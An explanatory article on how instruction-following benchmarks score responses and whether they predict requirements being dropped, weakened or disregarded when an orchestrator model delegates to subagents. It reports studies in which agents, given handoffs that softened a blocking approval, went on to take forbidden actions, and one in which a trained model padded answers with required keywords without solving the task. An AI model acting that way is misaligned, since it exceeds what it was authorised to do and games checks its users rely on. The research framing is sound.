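# Do instruction-following benchmarks predict which requirements survive delegation between AI models?

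## What does it mean for a requirement to survive delegation?

A large language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a program that produces text in reply to written instructions. An instruction-following benchmark is a fixed set of test requests with a method for checking whether a model's responses follow them. IFEval, FollowBench and ComplexBench are widely used examples. A typical request combines a task, such as writing a product description, with explicit conditions on the answer, such as a maximum length or a forbidden word. The model's score depends on how many of these conditions its answer meets.

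In all three benchmarks, the model that reads the request also writes the answer. In many current systems, one model reads the request and writes instructions for a second model, which may never see what the user wrote. If it doesn't, it can obey a user's requirement only if the first model passes it on. Obeying a requirement and passing it on are different tasks, and a model could be good at one and bad at the other.

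### Requirements, briefs and handoffs

A requirement is anything the user wants to be true of the final result, whoever produces it. A constraint is a requirement as written in a benchmark, worded precisely enough to score, such as "at most 150 words" rather than "keep it short".

A model delegates when it passes all or part of a task to another model that works from what it is told. The brief is the text that the delegating model writes to pass on the task. Most commonly, an orchestrator delegates to one or more subagents. Anthropic's guide *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) compares the orchestrator to a team lead who plans the work, assigns it and combines the results. *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) describes this pattern in the research feature of Claude, Anthropic's model. A lead agent creates subagents that search in parallel, merges their findings, and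 sends the merged report to another agent, which adds the citations.

The crucial detail is what a subagent can see, which *SearchSwarm* (Lan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) sets out formally. The main agent has the user's question *q* and a growing history *H* of its own reasoning and searches. To delegate, it writes a brief *b*. The subagent works in a separate context (the text a model has in front of it when it generates its next words), which contains nothing of *q* or *H* except what the main agent put into *b*. The subagent returns a report *r*, and the main agent sees nothing else of its work. In this system the main agent and the subagents are the same model, started afresh each time, so the barrier is between contexts and exists even when only one model is involved.

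Anthropic documents a similar rule for subagents in its developer tools, where the parent agent passes a subagent only the prompt it writes. The exception is a "fork", a subagent that copies the whole conversation. Developers can also write standing constraints into a subagent's system prompt, the instructions it always starts with, so that those requirements don't depend on the parent's prompt.

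In a handoff, one model or context passes a task to the next, and several handoffs in a row make a multi-hop chain. The word has a narrower meaning in some software. In OpenAI's *Handoffs*, a page of documentation for building agents, the receiving agent takes over the conversation and by default sees its full history. No one writes a brief, so no one can leave a requirement out of it, although a developer can add a filter that removes part of the history. OpenAI's *Orchestration and handoffs* contrasts this with "agents as tools", where a manager calls specialists for bounded jobs and keeps control of the final answer. This second arrangement is closer to the orchestrator and its subagents.

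An agent can also hand a task to itself. When a long job fills a model's limited context, compaction replaces that context with a summary so the same agent can continue. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the model writes the summary itself, keeping design decisions and unresolved bugs and discarding redundant tool output, according to Anthropic's *Effective context engineering for AI agents*. Anthropic warns in the same article that overly aggressive compaction can discard details whose importance only becomes clear later. Whether a requirement survives depends partly on where the user put it. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code automatically reloads most of its startup content after compaction, but a summary replaces the conversation. A word limit typed into the chat therefore survives only if the summary includes it.

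### The supplier notice

Suppose a purchasing manager asks an AI assistant for a notice to a supplier, with five requirements:

- it gives the delivery date (content);
- it has at most 150 words (quantity);
- it uses three bullet points (format);
- it mentions no prices (prohibition);
- it adds a customs note if the supplier is outside the EU (condition).

The assistant, acting as an orchestrator, looks up the order, writes a brief for a subagent that drafts correspondence, and puts the draft into the final reply. A careful brief would repeat all five requirements and add that the supplier is in, say, Turkey, because the subagent cannot apply the customs rule without knowing the country. When a requirement is conditional, the brief needs to include both the rule and the fact that triggers it.

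The orchestrator might instead write: "Draft a short notice to the supplier confirming delivery on 14 March. Bullet points would be good. Ideally leave out prices." This brief keeps the date but reduces the word limit to "short", turns the three bullet points and the ban on prices into suggestions, and omits the customs note. The subagent could follow it perfectly and still produce a notice that the manager has to send back.

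### Four points of failure

The earliest possible failure is misreading. The orchestrator might take the limit as 150 words per bullet point and faithfully pass on the wrong limit. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) reports a real case from web search experiments. The task was to find the release year of a book, *The Calamity Club*, but the orchestrator assumed the title belonged to a film and asked its subagent for the year of "the most notable film or short film" of that name. A subagent that follows this instruction exactly will look for the wrong thing.

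Omission is a simpler failure, in which the orchestrator interprets the requirement correctly but leaves it out of the brief. Little prevents this. *SemaClaw* (2026), a paper on the design of personal AI agents, notes that the interface between orchestrator and subagent is a natural-language prompt and not a typed contract, a form with fixed fields that software could check. Anthropic recommends that each brief contain an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear task boundaries. Its early lead agents wrote instructions like "research the semiconductor shortage", after which one subagent investigated the car-chip crisis of 2021 while two others duplicated each other's work on supply chains in 2025.

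A requirement missing from a brief is lost only if no later step applies it. For example, if three subagents each write one bullet point, the orchestrator may sensibly leave a 150-word limit out of their briefs and apply it when merging the drafts.

Weakening is harder to spot because the handoff still mentions the subject of the requirement. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a workflow in which a reviewer finds that nobody has approved sharing a vendor summary. The handoff text mentions the approval but presents it as a formality that should not delay the deadline. The next agent acknowledges that the approval is missing and asks to send the summary anyway.

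Separate evidence suggests that wording alone can change what a model does. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) tested conflicts between a system prompt and a user's request, with the system prompt's rule worded at three levels of strictness. Mean compliance rose from 78.3% at the simplest level to 93.2% at the next, then fell to 85.0% at the strictest. The tests used direct conflicts rather than briefs, so they do not measure how much compliance drops when a brief softens a requirement. They do suggest that stronger wording usually helps but can be overdone.

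The last of the four is disregard, in which the brief states the requirement at full strength but the model that produces the result breaks it anyway. The model may still remember the requirement when it does this. For *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026), researchers asked models to restate their constraints while developing ideas over several turns. In the runs they re-scored turn by turn, recall was at least 99.7% at every check. Yet when GPT-5.4 was put under pressure, its proposals fell short of full adherence in 3 of 38 runs (7.9%) after the first turn and 4 of 38 (10.5%) after the second. These few cases show that a model can recall a constraint and still break it, but not how often this happens. The orchestrator can cause the same failure at the end by adding a friendly closing paragraph that takes a compliant draft past the 150-word limit.

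Three measurements distinguish these failures. Retention is whether the requirement still appears in the text the next model receives. Binding force is whether a retained requirement is still stated as an obligation rather than as advice or background. Compliance is whether the final output or action satisfies the requirement. Omission is a failure of retention, and weakening is a failure of binding force. A misread requirement may look retained until someone compares the brief with the original request.

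Agents' compliance can make a handoff look successful even when it lost a requirement. In one experiment, Sun and colleagues gave agents a fixed set of handoff texts, 95.3% of which had weakened or dropped a blocking condition. The agents chose a forbidden action 85.2% of the time. When they were told to check for visible authorization first, the rate fell to 1.6%, even though the handoff texts were the same.

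### What a single-turn score covers

A single-turn score is a model's result on a benchmark that gives it the whole request in one message and scores one response. If the supplier notice were an item in such a benchmark, the model would see all five constraints exactly as their author wrote them. It might misread the word limit, or understand it and still write too much. The model loses the point in both cases, so you can't tell from the score alone which happened. Omission and weakening can't occur in the same sense as in delegation, because the model never writes a brief.

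| Failure | What happens to the 150-word limit | Does a single-turn benchmark test for it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreading | The orchestrator takes it as 150 words per bullet point | Yes, as a broken constraint |
| Omission | The brief contains no limit | No |
| Weakening | The brief contains "ideally fairly short" | No |
| Disregard | The brief contains the limit and the notice runs to 210 words | Yes, as a broken constraint |

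IFEval has 541 prompts built from 25 types of instruction that a program can verify, such as a word count. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) identifies this reliance on automatic checks as both the strength and the limit of such tests, since they can measure only what is observable in the output text. They don't measure the quality of intermediate texts, such as the brief one model writes for another.

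A model also has to treat a requirement differently when it writes a brief. It obeys "at most 150 words" by writing a short notice, but passes the limit on by copying the phrase into a brief that may itself run well past 150 words. A model that applied "mention no prices" to its own brief might leave out the sentence banning prices. IFEval does not require a model to write briefs, but some benchmarks do involve delegation. The agent instructions in *MS-Eval* (2026), a benchmark of subagent delegation and orchestration, call for self-contained briefs with explicit constraints, expected deliverables and acceptance criteria.

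### Default compliance

Suppose the finished notice mentions no prices. The orchestrator may have told the subagent not to mention them, or the brief may have left out the ban and the subagent, writing about a delivery date, had no reason to mention them. Default compliance is how often a model satisfies a requirement it was never given.

Models can meet a requirement a substantial share of the time without being told about it, even when the requirement is a prohibition. In the experiments in *Don't Say It!* (2026), models had to describe a target word without using any word on a forbidden list, as in the party game Taboo. Gemma-3-4b-it, a small Google model, succeeded 91.2% of the time when given the list and 34.0% when not. The rate can be higher for general writing constraints. *UNSPECIFIC* (2026) found that articles already satisfied more than half of its "common" constraints before those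 constraints were imposed.

A little arithmetic shows what this does to a delegation test. Let *R* be the share of handoffs that retain a requirement, *c* the compliance rate when the brief contains it, and *d* the default compliance rate. Leaving weakened requirements aside, overall compliance is

*C* = *R* × *c* + (1 − *R*) × *d*.

With Gemma's Taboo figures, an orchestrator that dropped the ban from half of its briefs would still see about 63% compliance. If models met a requirement 90% of the time without being told and 95% of the time when told, dropping it from every brief would lower compliance by only five points. The ban on prices is probably like this. The customs note is probably different because few writers would add one unprompted. If it were missing from a notice to a Turkish supplier, that would point to a failure somewhere along the way. A notice to a German supplier should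 have no customs note, so a correct notice does not show whether the rule reached the writer.

Ordinary benchmark scores have the same weakness. *Harness-IF* (Huang, Que et al., 2026) tested 12 models as coding agents and separated out the rules that go against what a model tends to do unprompted. It identified these rules by rerunning tasks without the rule where possible, and used curated labels otherwise. Every model did worse on these rules than on the full set, by 3.6 to 7.4 percentage points. Because these rules account for about half of the verdicts in the full set, the gap between them and the remaining rules is roughly twice as large. The paper's comparison of benchmarks lists IFEval and ComplexBench as having no control for default behaviour. *Harness-IF* also leaves a conditional rule unscored when its condition never arises, which is the right treatment for the German supplier.

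A fair test of delegation must therefore check the brief as well as the result, or include a comparison run in which the subagent never receives the requirement.

### Three forms of the question

Whether single-turn scores predict losses in delegation can mean three things, and the answers need not agree.

A company choosing an orchestrator wants to know whether a model that scores higher than another on IFEval also drops fewer requirements from its briefs. Testing this requires a reasonable number of models, each with a benchmark score and a measured retention rate.

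A workflow designer may care more about types of requirement. Even if models break length limits more often than bans, they may not leave length limits out of briefs more often. A length limit can be hard to obey but is easy to copy into a brief, while an orchestrator might cut a customs condition that seems not to apply, even though it would be easy to obey once stated.

The most demanding form concerns individual requirements, such as whether the customs note in this request will be the one that disappears. Huang and colleagues found that models largely agree on which rules are hard to follow. Across 242 rules, the correlation between a single model's pass rates and the group average averaged 0.80. If orchestrators also dropped the rules that are hard to follow, a single list of those rules could warn users of many different models. But it is just as possible that stronger models lose fewer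 requirements overall, and that the ones they lose are unrelated to the constraints they fail on a benchmark. In that case, benchmark scores would help users choose an orchestrator but not decide which line of its brief to check.

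## How do IFEval, FollowBench and ComplexBench score a response?

A benchmark can give a response that satisfies four of five constraints 80%, or zero because the user did not get everything they asked for. The first method credits each constraint separately and produces a per-constraint rate. The second gives credit only when every constraint holds and produces an all-constraints rate, which is usually lower. IFEval, FollowBench and ComplexBench each use one or both of these rates. They differ in which constraints they include, who decides whether a constraint holds, and whether a model that breaks one constraint also loses credit for others.

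IFEval calls a single constraint an "instruction" and the whole request a "prompt", while FollowBench and ComplexBench call the whole request an "instruction".

### IFEval

Zhou, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models*, limited their benchmark, IFEval, to constraints that a short program can check, because human graders are slow and expensive and language model graders can be wrong. A program can check whether a text has between 450 and 500 words, but not whether its tone is funny. IFEval has 25 types of constraint in nine groups.

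| Group | Number of types | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Keywords | 4 | Leave out certain words |
| Language | 1 | Write the whole response in one given language |
| Length | 4 | Write at most a given number of words |
| Detectable content | 2 | Add a postscript |
| Detectable format | 6 | Use exactly a given number of bullet points |
| Combination | 2 | Repeat the request before answering it |
| Letter case | 3 | Use only lowercase letters |
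| Start and end | 2 | Finish with an exact phrase |
| Punctuation | 1 | Use no commas |

To make the 541 prompts, Zhou and colleagues added one to three randomly chosen constraints to a simple task such as writing an essay. They then used a language model to remove illogical combinations and to vary the wording, and edited the results by hand. Without varied wording, a model might do well by recognising one familiar phrase.

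The programs check only the constraints. One published example asks who built the first artificial ice rink and sets a limit of fewer than 487 words. The response gives a name, a place and a year. It passes, and would pass even if the name were wrong. Almost any sensible answer would stay under the limit without being told to, so meeting it reveals little.

Under strict scoring, the program checks the response exactly as the model wrote it, so it sometimes fails a response that a person would accept. For example, if an email must end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, the asterisks that mark bold text prevent an exact match. Loose scoring also checks edited versions of the response, made by removing bold and italic markers, the first line, the last line, or any combination of these. Including the original, this gives eight versions, and the constraint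 counts as satisfied if any of them passes.

Removing the first line deletes openings like "Sure, here it is:", and removing the last line deletes closings like "Hope it helps." But a response that breaks an instruction can also pass because of these edits. For example, an essay slightly over the length limit may fall under it once the program deletes the first line. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend loose scoring as a complement to strict scoring, not a replacement.

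### Which number is the IFEval score?

IFEval reports instruction-level accuracy (the share of constraints met) and prompt-level accuracy (the share of responses that meet all their constraints) under both strict and loose scoring, so each model has four scores. GPT-4's scores from November 2023, now only of historical interest, show how far apart the four can be.

| GPT-4, November 2023 | Strict | Loose |
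|---|---|---|
| Prompt level (every constraint holds) | 76.9% | 79.3% |
| Instruction level (each constraint counts separately) | 83.6% | 85.4% |

All four scores come from the same responses, yet the highest is 8.5 points above the lowest. Researchers differ on which to report. *VerIF* (2025) gives prompt-level strict accuracy, the strictest of the four. Li, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *When Thinking Fails*, use instruction-level loose accuracy, the most lenient. *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026) averages all four, which would have given 81.3% for GPT-4 in 2023. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* (2026) reports both strict scores but labels the prompt-level one "Acc_ins", which readers could easily mistake for IFEval's instruction-level accuracy.

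Anyone comparing two models with figures from different papers needs to check which metric each paper used, since the metric can affect the score more than the model does. The best metric depends on the question. The prompt-level score suits the purchasing manager who needs all five requirements in the supplier notice, while a workflow designer who wants to know how often models break length limits needs instruction-level results.

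### FollowBench

Jiang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *FollowBench*, set out to find how many constraints a model can handle before it starts to fail. They took simple requests and added one constraint at a time, so that a request at level 1 has one constraint and a request at level 5 has five. The benchmark contains 820 requests, or 164 sets of five. Each set belongs to one of five categories or to a mixed group:

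- **Content** constraints narrow what the answer is about. "Recommend 5 films" becomes a request for five Chinese films, then for five Chinese films released before 1990.
- **Situation** constraints add background that the answer should fit. Someone who wants to be more productive at home mentions that they work remotely, then that they have a small child.
- **Style** constraints control the manner of writing, such as imitating Shakespeare and then adding some humour.
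- **Format** constraints control the layout, such as a table with two named columns and then a limit of 20 words for each explanation.
- **Example** constraints require the model to follow a pattern shown in sample questions and answers, while misleading samples use a different pattern.

What counts as five constraints varies by category. In the example category, a higher level adds another misleading sample but no new rule. In the situation category, it adds a fact, and the model has to work out what that fact implies for the answer. The supplier's location in Turkey is this kind of fact. The supplier notice as a whole would belong to the mixed group, which has 85 of the 820 requests.

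FollowBench has three metrics. For a set of *m* requests at level *n*, let *s*ᵢⱼ be 1 if the response to request *i* satisfies constraint *j*, and 0 if it does not. The hard satisfaction rate is

*HSR* = (1/*m*) × Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ × *s*ᵢ₂ × … × *s*ᵢₙ).

A single zero makes the whole product zero, so this is an all-constraints rate. The soft satisfaction rate adds the same values instead of multiplying them, which makes it a per-constraint rate:

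*SSR* = (1/*mn*) × Σᵢ (*s*ᵢ₁ + *s*ᵢ₂ + … + *s*ᵢₙ).

FollowBench's hard and soft satisfaction rates are always equal at level 1, because there is only one constraint to satisfy. They differ at higher levels. At level 5, the version of GPT-4 tested in 2023 had a hard satisfaction rate of 61.9% and a soft satisfaction rate of 72.3%.

The third metric, consistent satisfaction levels, describes a whole set of requests. It counts how many levels in a row a model gets completely right, starting from level 1. With *g* sets,

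*CSL* = (1/*g*) × Σᵢ *L*ᵢ,

where *L*ᵢ is the highest level in set *i* that the model reaches without failing any level on the way. *L*ᵢ is 0 if the model fails at level 1 and 5 if it never fails. GPT-4's average in 2023 was 3.3.

FollowBench counts how many levels in a row a model passes, starting from level 1, and presents this number as an estimate of the most constraints the model can follow. The estimate can be too low because models answer each level as a separate request and can fail one level but pass a higher one. When GPT-4 failed a level, it also failed the later ones only 42.2% of the time. A model that passes levels 1, 3, 4 and 5 but fails level 2 scores 1 for that set, the same as a model that can't follow more than one constraint.

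FollowBench uses programs to check responses to closed-ended requests. Nearly half of its requests are open-ended with no reference answer, and GPT-4 judges the responses to these. GPT-4 is given the original request and every later version, so that it can identify each constraint as it was added, and it answers yes or no for each one. Jiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with three human experts on whether each of 100 responses satisfied all its constraints. GPT-4 agreed with the experts' majority verdict 88% of the time, but only 79% of the time without the earlier versions of the request.

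The language model judge agrees with the experts on about seven verdicts in eight, slightly more often than the experts agree with each other (85%). Because it still disagrees with them on the rest, a gap of two or three points between models on the open-ended requests may come from the judge.

Comparing scores from different judges is even riskier. *Cross-Relational Preference Learning for Better LLM Instruction Following* replaces the original judge with GPT-4o-mini, a smaller OpenAI model. In *ComplexIF*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that changing the judge on their own benchmark moved a model's score by 5 to 9 points but hardly changed the ranking of models. Rankings within one FollowBench study are therefore more trustworthy than scores compared across two studies.

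### ComplexBench

In most earlier benchmarks, constraints sit side by side and a response has to satisfy all of them at once. Wen, Ke and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition*, argue that real requests often have more structure than this. Their benchmark, ComplexBench, has 1,150 requests that combine constraints in four ways:

- **And** requires several constraints at once, such as a summary in bullet points of at most 100 words.
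- **Chain** sets tasks to complete in order, such as giving the year of a painting, then its background, then its influence.
- **Selection** makes the task depend on a condition, such as describing a painting in English if it shows an animal and in Chinese if it does not.
- **Nested** structures put one of these inside another, such as a condition that applies only if an earlier condition was true.

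The customs note is a simple selection. To check how common such structures are, Wen and colleagues took 300 everyday requests and 300 professional requests from a chat service with more than a million daily users. The everyday requests were mostly simple, while the professional ones included more selections and nested structures. This suggests that IFEval and FollowBench leave out structures that matter more to businesses than to casual users.

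ComplexBench sorts its constraints into four types, which divide into 19 narrower dimensions. Lexical constraints concern particular words, format constraints concern layout and length, and semantic constraints concern things like topic and tone. Utility constraints include being factual and doing the basic task. A response that names the wrong builder for the ice rink could therefore lose credit in ComplexBench, but not in IFEval.

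In ComplexBench's two-branch selections, the human writers had originally made the first branch correct about 70% of the time. A model that always chose the first branch would have looked much better at reading conditions than it was. Wen and colleagues rewrote the conditions so that the correct branch was equally likely to appear in each position.

ComplexBench has 5,306 yes-or-no questions for scoring responses, covering each constraint and each composition. If a program can answer a question, such as one about length, a language model extracts the relevant part of the response and the program checks it. GPT-4 answers the remaining questions directly. The programs make a large difference because language models are poor at counting. On the questions that a program could answer, this combined method agreed with human graders 95.4% of the time, compared with 82.0% for GPT-4 alone. On open-ended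 questions, agreement was 86.3%.

Extraction also lets ComplexBench address the problem that IFEval handles with loose scoring. Instead of deleting the first and last lines whatever they contain, a model can pick out the text that the constraint applies to. The disadvantage is that a model's mistake can now affect even a mechanical check such as a word count.

After answering every question, the evaluator applies the dependencies between them. Let *r* be 1 if the answer to a question is yes and 0 if it is no, and let *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on be the answers to the questions on which it depends. The final result for the question is

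*r*′ = *r* × *p*₁ × *p*₂ × …

In a selection, every question about the branch depends on whether the response followed the correct branch. In a chain, the questions about each task depend on the answers for the previous task. If a prerequisite fails, every question that depends on it also fails, even if the response meets the requirement being checked.

The reasoning is that a detail has little value when it belongs to the wrong task. A response that ignores the rule for suppliers outside the EU shouldn't earn credit for accidentally satisfying a detail of that rule. Human graders offer some support for this. Wen and colleagues asked people which of two responses was better, or whether they were equal. The scores agreed with these verdicts for 61.4% of pairs with the dependency rule and 57.4% without it, a small improvement that still leaves plenty of disagreement.

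The overall score is the sum of all the *r*′ values divided by the number of questions in the benchmark. It is a per-constraint rate in which one mistake can count several times. Suppose a chain has two tasks with three questions each, and the response makes one mistake in the first task. It satisfies five of the six questions but gets credit for only two, because the mistake also causes all three questions in the second task to fail. Low scores on chains therefore partly reflect this rule and do not by themselves show that models break more constraints in later tasks.

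Wen and colleagues also ran a stricter test for selections. They grouped requests that differed only in the fact that decides the condition, such as whether a painting shows the *Mona Lisa* or a galloping horse. A model got credit only if it answered every request in the group without a mistake. For the supplier notice, a group would have one version for a Turkish supplier and one for a German supplier. A model that added a customs note to every notice would pass the Turkish version but fail the group. For conditional requirements, this test nearly controls for default compliance, which the main score does not. In 2024, GPT-4 got only 14.9% of the groups right when the conditions had more than one layer.

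### Scoring one supplier notice

Suppose the purchasing manager's supplier is in Turkey and a single model answers the request without delegating. Its reply opens with "Certainly, here is the notice for your supplier:" followed by a 148-word notice. The notice gives the delivery date as 14 March, uses three bullet points and mentions no prices. It has no customs note. With the opening line, the reply is 156 words long, six over the limit.

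IFEval can represent only part of this request. Its prompts have at most three constraints, and none of its 25 constraint types is conditional, so the customs rule must be dropped. A reasonable version would keep the word limit and the three bullet points and replace the ban on prices with a ban on the word "price", although "€40 per unit" would then pass. Under strict scoring, the reply breaks the word limit but satisfies the other two constraints, so it scores 67% at the instruction level and 0% at the prompt level. Under loose scoring, the program removes the opening line and counts 148 words, so the reply passes all three constraints and scores 100% at both levels.

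FollowBench could add the five requirements one at a time, from level 1 to level 5. At level 5, the judge should find that the reply gives the date, uses three bullet points and leaves out prices, but is too long and has no customs note. The soft satisfaction rate is then 60% and the hard satisfaction rate is zero. If the judge miscounts the words or ignores the opening line, the soft rate rises to 80%. Calculating the consistent satisfaction levels also requires the model's replies at the other four levels. If the model passed levels 1, 2 and 4 but failed level 3, its result for this set would be 2.

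ComplexBench can represent the condition too. To show the effect of a dependency, suppose the rule for suppliers outside the EU also says to write the month as a word, so that nobody confuses it with the day. An evaluator might then ask seven questions.

| Question | Answer on its own | Answer after dependencies |
|---|---|---|
| Does the notice give the delivery date? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it have at most 150 words? | Yes | Yes |
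| Does it use three bullet points? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it leave out prices? | Yes | Yes |
| Does it follow the rule for suppliers outside the EU? | No | No |
| Does it have a customs note? | No | No |
| Does it write the month as a word? | Yes | No |

The notice meets the word limit because the extraction step should leave out the opening line. It writes "March" as a word but loses credit for this because it didn't follow the rule that the detail belongs to. This lowers its score from five out of seven (71%) to four out of seven (57%).

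| Scoring method | Constraints or questions | Share satisfied | Does everything hold? |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval, strict | 3 | 67% | No |
| IFEval, loose | 3 | 100% | Yes |
| FollowBench, level 5 | 5 | 60% | No |
| ComplexBench | 7 | 57% | Not part of the main score |

The manager would probably forgive the opening line, which takes a second to delete, but a missing customs note could hold up the delivery. Yet the opening line is the only fault that can affect the IFEval score.

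### InFoBench and IFBench

ComplexBench took its overall formula from an earlier benchmark, InFoBench. Before InFoBench, evaluators often gave a whole response one mark for quality, which made it hard to know what the response had got wrong. *InFoBench* (Qin, Song and colleagues, 2024) splits 500 requests into 2,250 yes-or-no questions. One request, for ten one-sentence hotel reviews, half positive and half negative, followed by a two-sentence summary, becomes eight questions. If even one review runs to two sentences, the answer to the question about length is "no". The score, called the decomposed requirements following ratio, is the share of questions answered "yes". Three experts agreed more often when they answered these questions than when they rated responses from 1 to 5. Their agreement was 0.53 for the questions and 0.28 for the ratings, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect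 agreement. InFoBench has no dependency rule, so the seven answers about the supplier notice would score 71%.

IFBench keeps IFEval's method but replaces its constraints. Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*. They suspected that models had learned IFEval's 25 types of constraint without getting better at following constraints in general. They wrote 58 new types, such as keeping a 2:1 ratio of statements to questions, and added one or two of them to each of 300 prompts. Most of the prompts were built on unpublished requests from real chat users. Programs check the responses, again with strict and loose scoring. In mid-2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%. Tülu 3 8B, a small open model, scored 82.4% on IFEval and 28.9% on IFBench.

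The drop does not prove that models had overfitted to IFEval, because Pyatkin and colleagues deliberately chose difficult constraints, such as writing a text in which each word starts with the next letter of the alphabet. Their training experiment is stronger evidence of overfitting. They trained a model on IFEval's types of constraint but changed the numbers, such as limits of 20 to 40 sentences in training and 1 to 20 in the test. It did consistently worse than models whose training had included the numbers used in the test. If a model struggles with a familiar rule because the number is new, a high IFEval score is weak evidence of how well it will follow a rule it has never seen.

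Training a model for these scores can also make its answers worse. Pyatkin and colleagues asked one of their trained models how far a flower shop should cut its prices to make the most profit, and required certain keywords in the answer. The model kept repeating the keywords in bold and never solved the problem. Programs that check only the constraints would not penalise this answer.

### Scores in 2026

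IFEval no longer separates the best models. Xu and colleagues describe frontier models' scores on it as near perfect. In June 2026, LLM Stats, a website that compiles benchmark results, listed Qwen3.5-27B as the best open-weight model, at 95.0%, though how to interpret that figure depends on which of IFEval's four accuracies it is. If the 541 prompts are treated as a random sample, a prompt-level accuracy of 95% has a margin of error of about 1.8 points in each direction, so a model at 94% may be just as good as one at 95%.

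Ai2 (2026), the institute behind IFBench, reports that the independent testing company Artificial Analysis also uses it to compare new models. The company publishes IFBench scores alongside the cost and time each model needs per task. The scores below 50% date from mid-2025 and are probably out of date, since training on similar constraints can raise them considerably. Pyatkin and colleagues wrote 29 more types of constraint for training. Training one version of Tülu 3 8B on these and IFEval's types raised its IFBench score from 25.5% to 44.6%.

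It is hard to tell how current models rank on ComplexBench and FollowBench. The original FollowBench scores are for models from 2023, and newer scores are hard to compare with them because the judge has changed. Li and colleagues report ComplexBench results from 2025, using scoring rules they translated into English. Claude 3.7 Sonnet satisfied 90.6% of constraints on IFEval and 69.8% on ComplexBench, while DeepSeek-V3 satisfied 85.2% and 71.2%, respectively. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures do not show how well the best current models would do.

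The choice of benchmark can change how models rank. In 2024, Wen and colleagues compared IFEval and ComplexBench across nine models and found a correlation of 0.81, so a model that did well on one generally did well on the other. But Llama-3-70B-Instruct beat GPT-4 on IFEval by 78.9% to 75.4% and lost to it on ComplexBench by 75.7% to 80.0%. Wen and colleagues attributed the reversal mainly to requests with complex structures, which IFEval does not contain.

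## What happens as more constraints are added to one request?

A model that satisfies 90% of constraints will often fail a request that contains several. If *p* is the per-constraint rate, *k* is the number of constraints, and each constraint succeeds or fails independently of the others, the chance of satisfying all of them is

*P* = *p*ᵏ.

| Per-constraint rate | 1 constraint | 3 constraints | 5 constraints | 10 constraints |
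|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 99% | 97% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 95% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 90% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
| 80% | 80% | 51% | 33% | 11% |

Real failures may not be independent, so the all-constraints rate could differ from the 33% in the table, which is the average if failures are independent. Suppose a model writes ten supplier notices with five requirements each and breaks ten of the 50 requirements, so its per-constraint rate is 80%. If it breaks one requirement in every notice, the all-constraints rate is 0% and the manager can't use any of the notices as written. If it breaks all five requirements in two notices, the other eight are perfect and the rate is 80%. Other patterns of failure give rates between these two.

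The table also uses the same *p* for every list length. In practice, models usually get worse at satisfying each constraint as more are added.

### Results for up to ten constraints

FollowBench, which adds one constraint at a time, shows both effects in models from 2023. These are the results for the strongest model it tested and one of the weakest.

| Model and rate | Level 1 | Level 2 | Level 3 | Level 4 | Level 5 |
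|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, per constraint | 84.7% | 77.0% | 75.3% | 77.0% | 72.3% |
| GPT-4, all constraints | 84.7% | 75.6% | 70.8% | 73.9% | 61.9% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, per constraint | 60.9% | 55.3% | 51.2% | 47.9% | 45.0% |
| ChatGLM3-6B, all constraints | 60.9% | 46.6% | 36.7% | 27.8% | 21.4% |

GPT-4's failures on individual constraints were far from independent. Jiang and colleagues found that it met every constraint in 61.9% of level 5 requests, whereas independent failures would give about 20% (its per-constraint rate raised to the fifth power). One likely reason is that higher levels of the example category add no new rule that the model could break separately.

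GPT-4 also did better at level 4 than at level 3. *When Instructions Multiply* (Harada, Yamazaki and colleagues, 2025) points out that FollowBench's mixed group has only 17 requests per level and relies on a language model as judge, so its scores can rise when they should fall. Their own benchmark, ManyIFEval, attaches between one and ten compatible constraints to the same 216 writing tasks and checks every constraint with a program. For all the models they tested, the share of responses that met every constraint fell as constraints were added.

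The size of the decline depends heavily on the judge. When programs checked the responses, 57.4% satisfied all five constraints and 21.3% satisfied all ten. When GPT-4o judged them, the figures were 81.5% and 65.7%. A lenient judge can therefore hide most of the decline, although Harada and colleagues did not give GPT-4o the step-by-step history of the request that FollowBench gives its judge.

The decline was regular enough to predict from the number of constraints alone. A statistical model fitted to requests with up to nine constraints predicted how often responses would meet all ten, with an average error of about three percentage points.

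### The Constraint Saturation Evaluation

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Vasileva, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. It uses the Constraint Saturation Evaluation to test 15 models on requests with one to 12 constraints. The evaluation has 36 types of constraint, all checked by programs. One sample request asks for a short essay on renewable energy that never uses the letter "e", has exactly three paragraphs of at least two sentences each, uses no word longer than eight letters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind".

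Vasileva drew the constraints at random, discarded combinations that no text could satisfy, and shuffled their order. She also checked that the constraints in longer requests were not individually harder than those in shorter ones. The benchmark has no conditional rules like the customs note and no constraints that need judgement, such as tone.

Averaged over the 15 models, the per-constraint rate closely followed

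*p*(*k*) = 72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

Each added constraint thus reduces the rate to 92.2% of its previous value. Vasileva fitted this curve to requests with up to eight constraints, and it predicted the rates for nine to 12 with an average error of 0.2 percentage points. With eight constraints, models satisfied about 41% of the constraints but satisfied all eight in only 5.7% of requests. With 12, they satisfied all of them in 1.4% of requests.

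Results varied widely between the models behind these averages. Across all request lengths, GPT-5.5 satisfied 79.8% of constraints and 64.2% of full requests, while Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 satisfied 15.5% and 7.2%. Vasileva concludes that reliable instruction following breaks down beyond five or six constraints, but that threshold is too high for most of the models. Twelve of the 15 fell below a 50% success rate on full requests at three constraints or fewer. GPT-5.5 stayed above 50% at every length up to six constraints, and Claude 4.7 Opus did so up to five.

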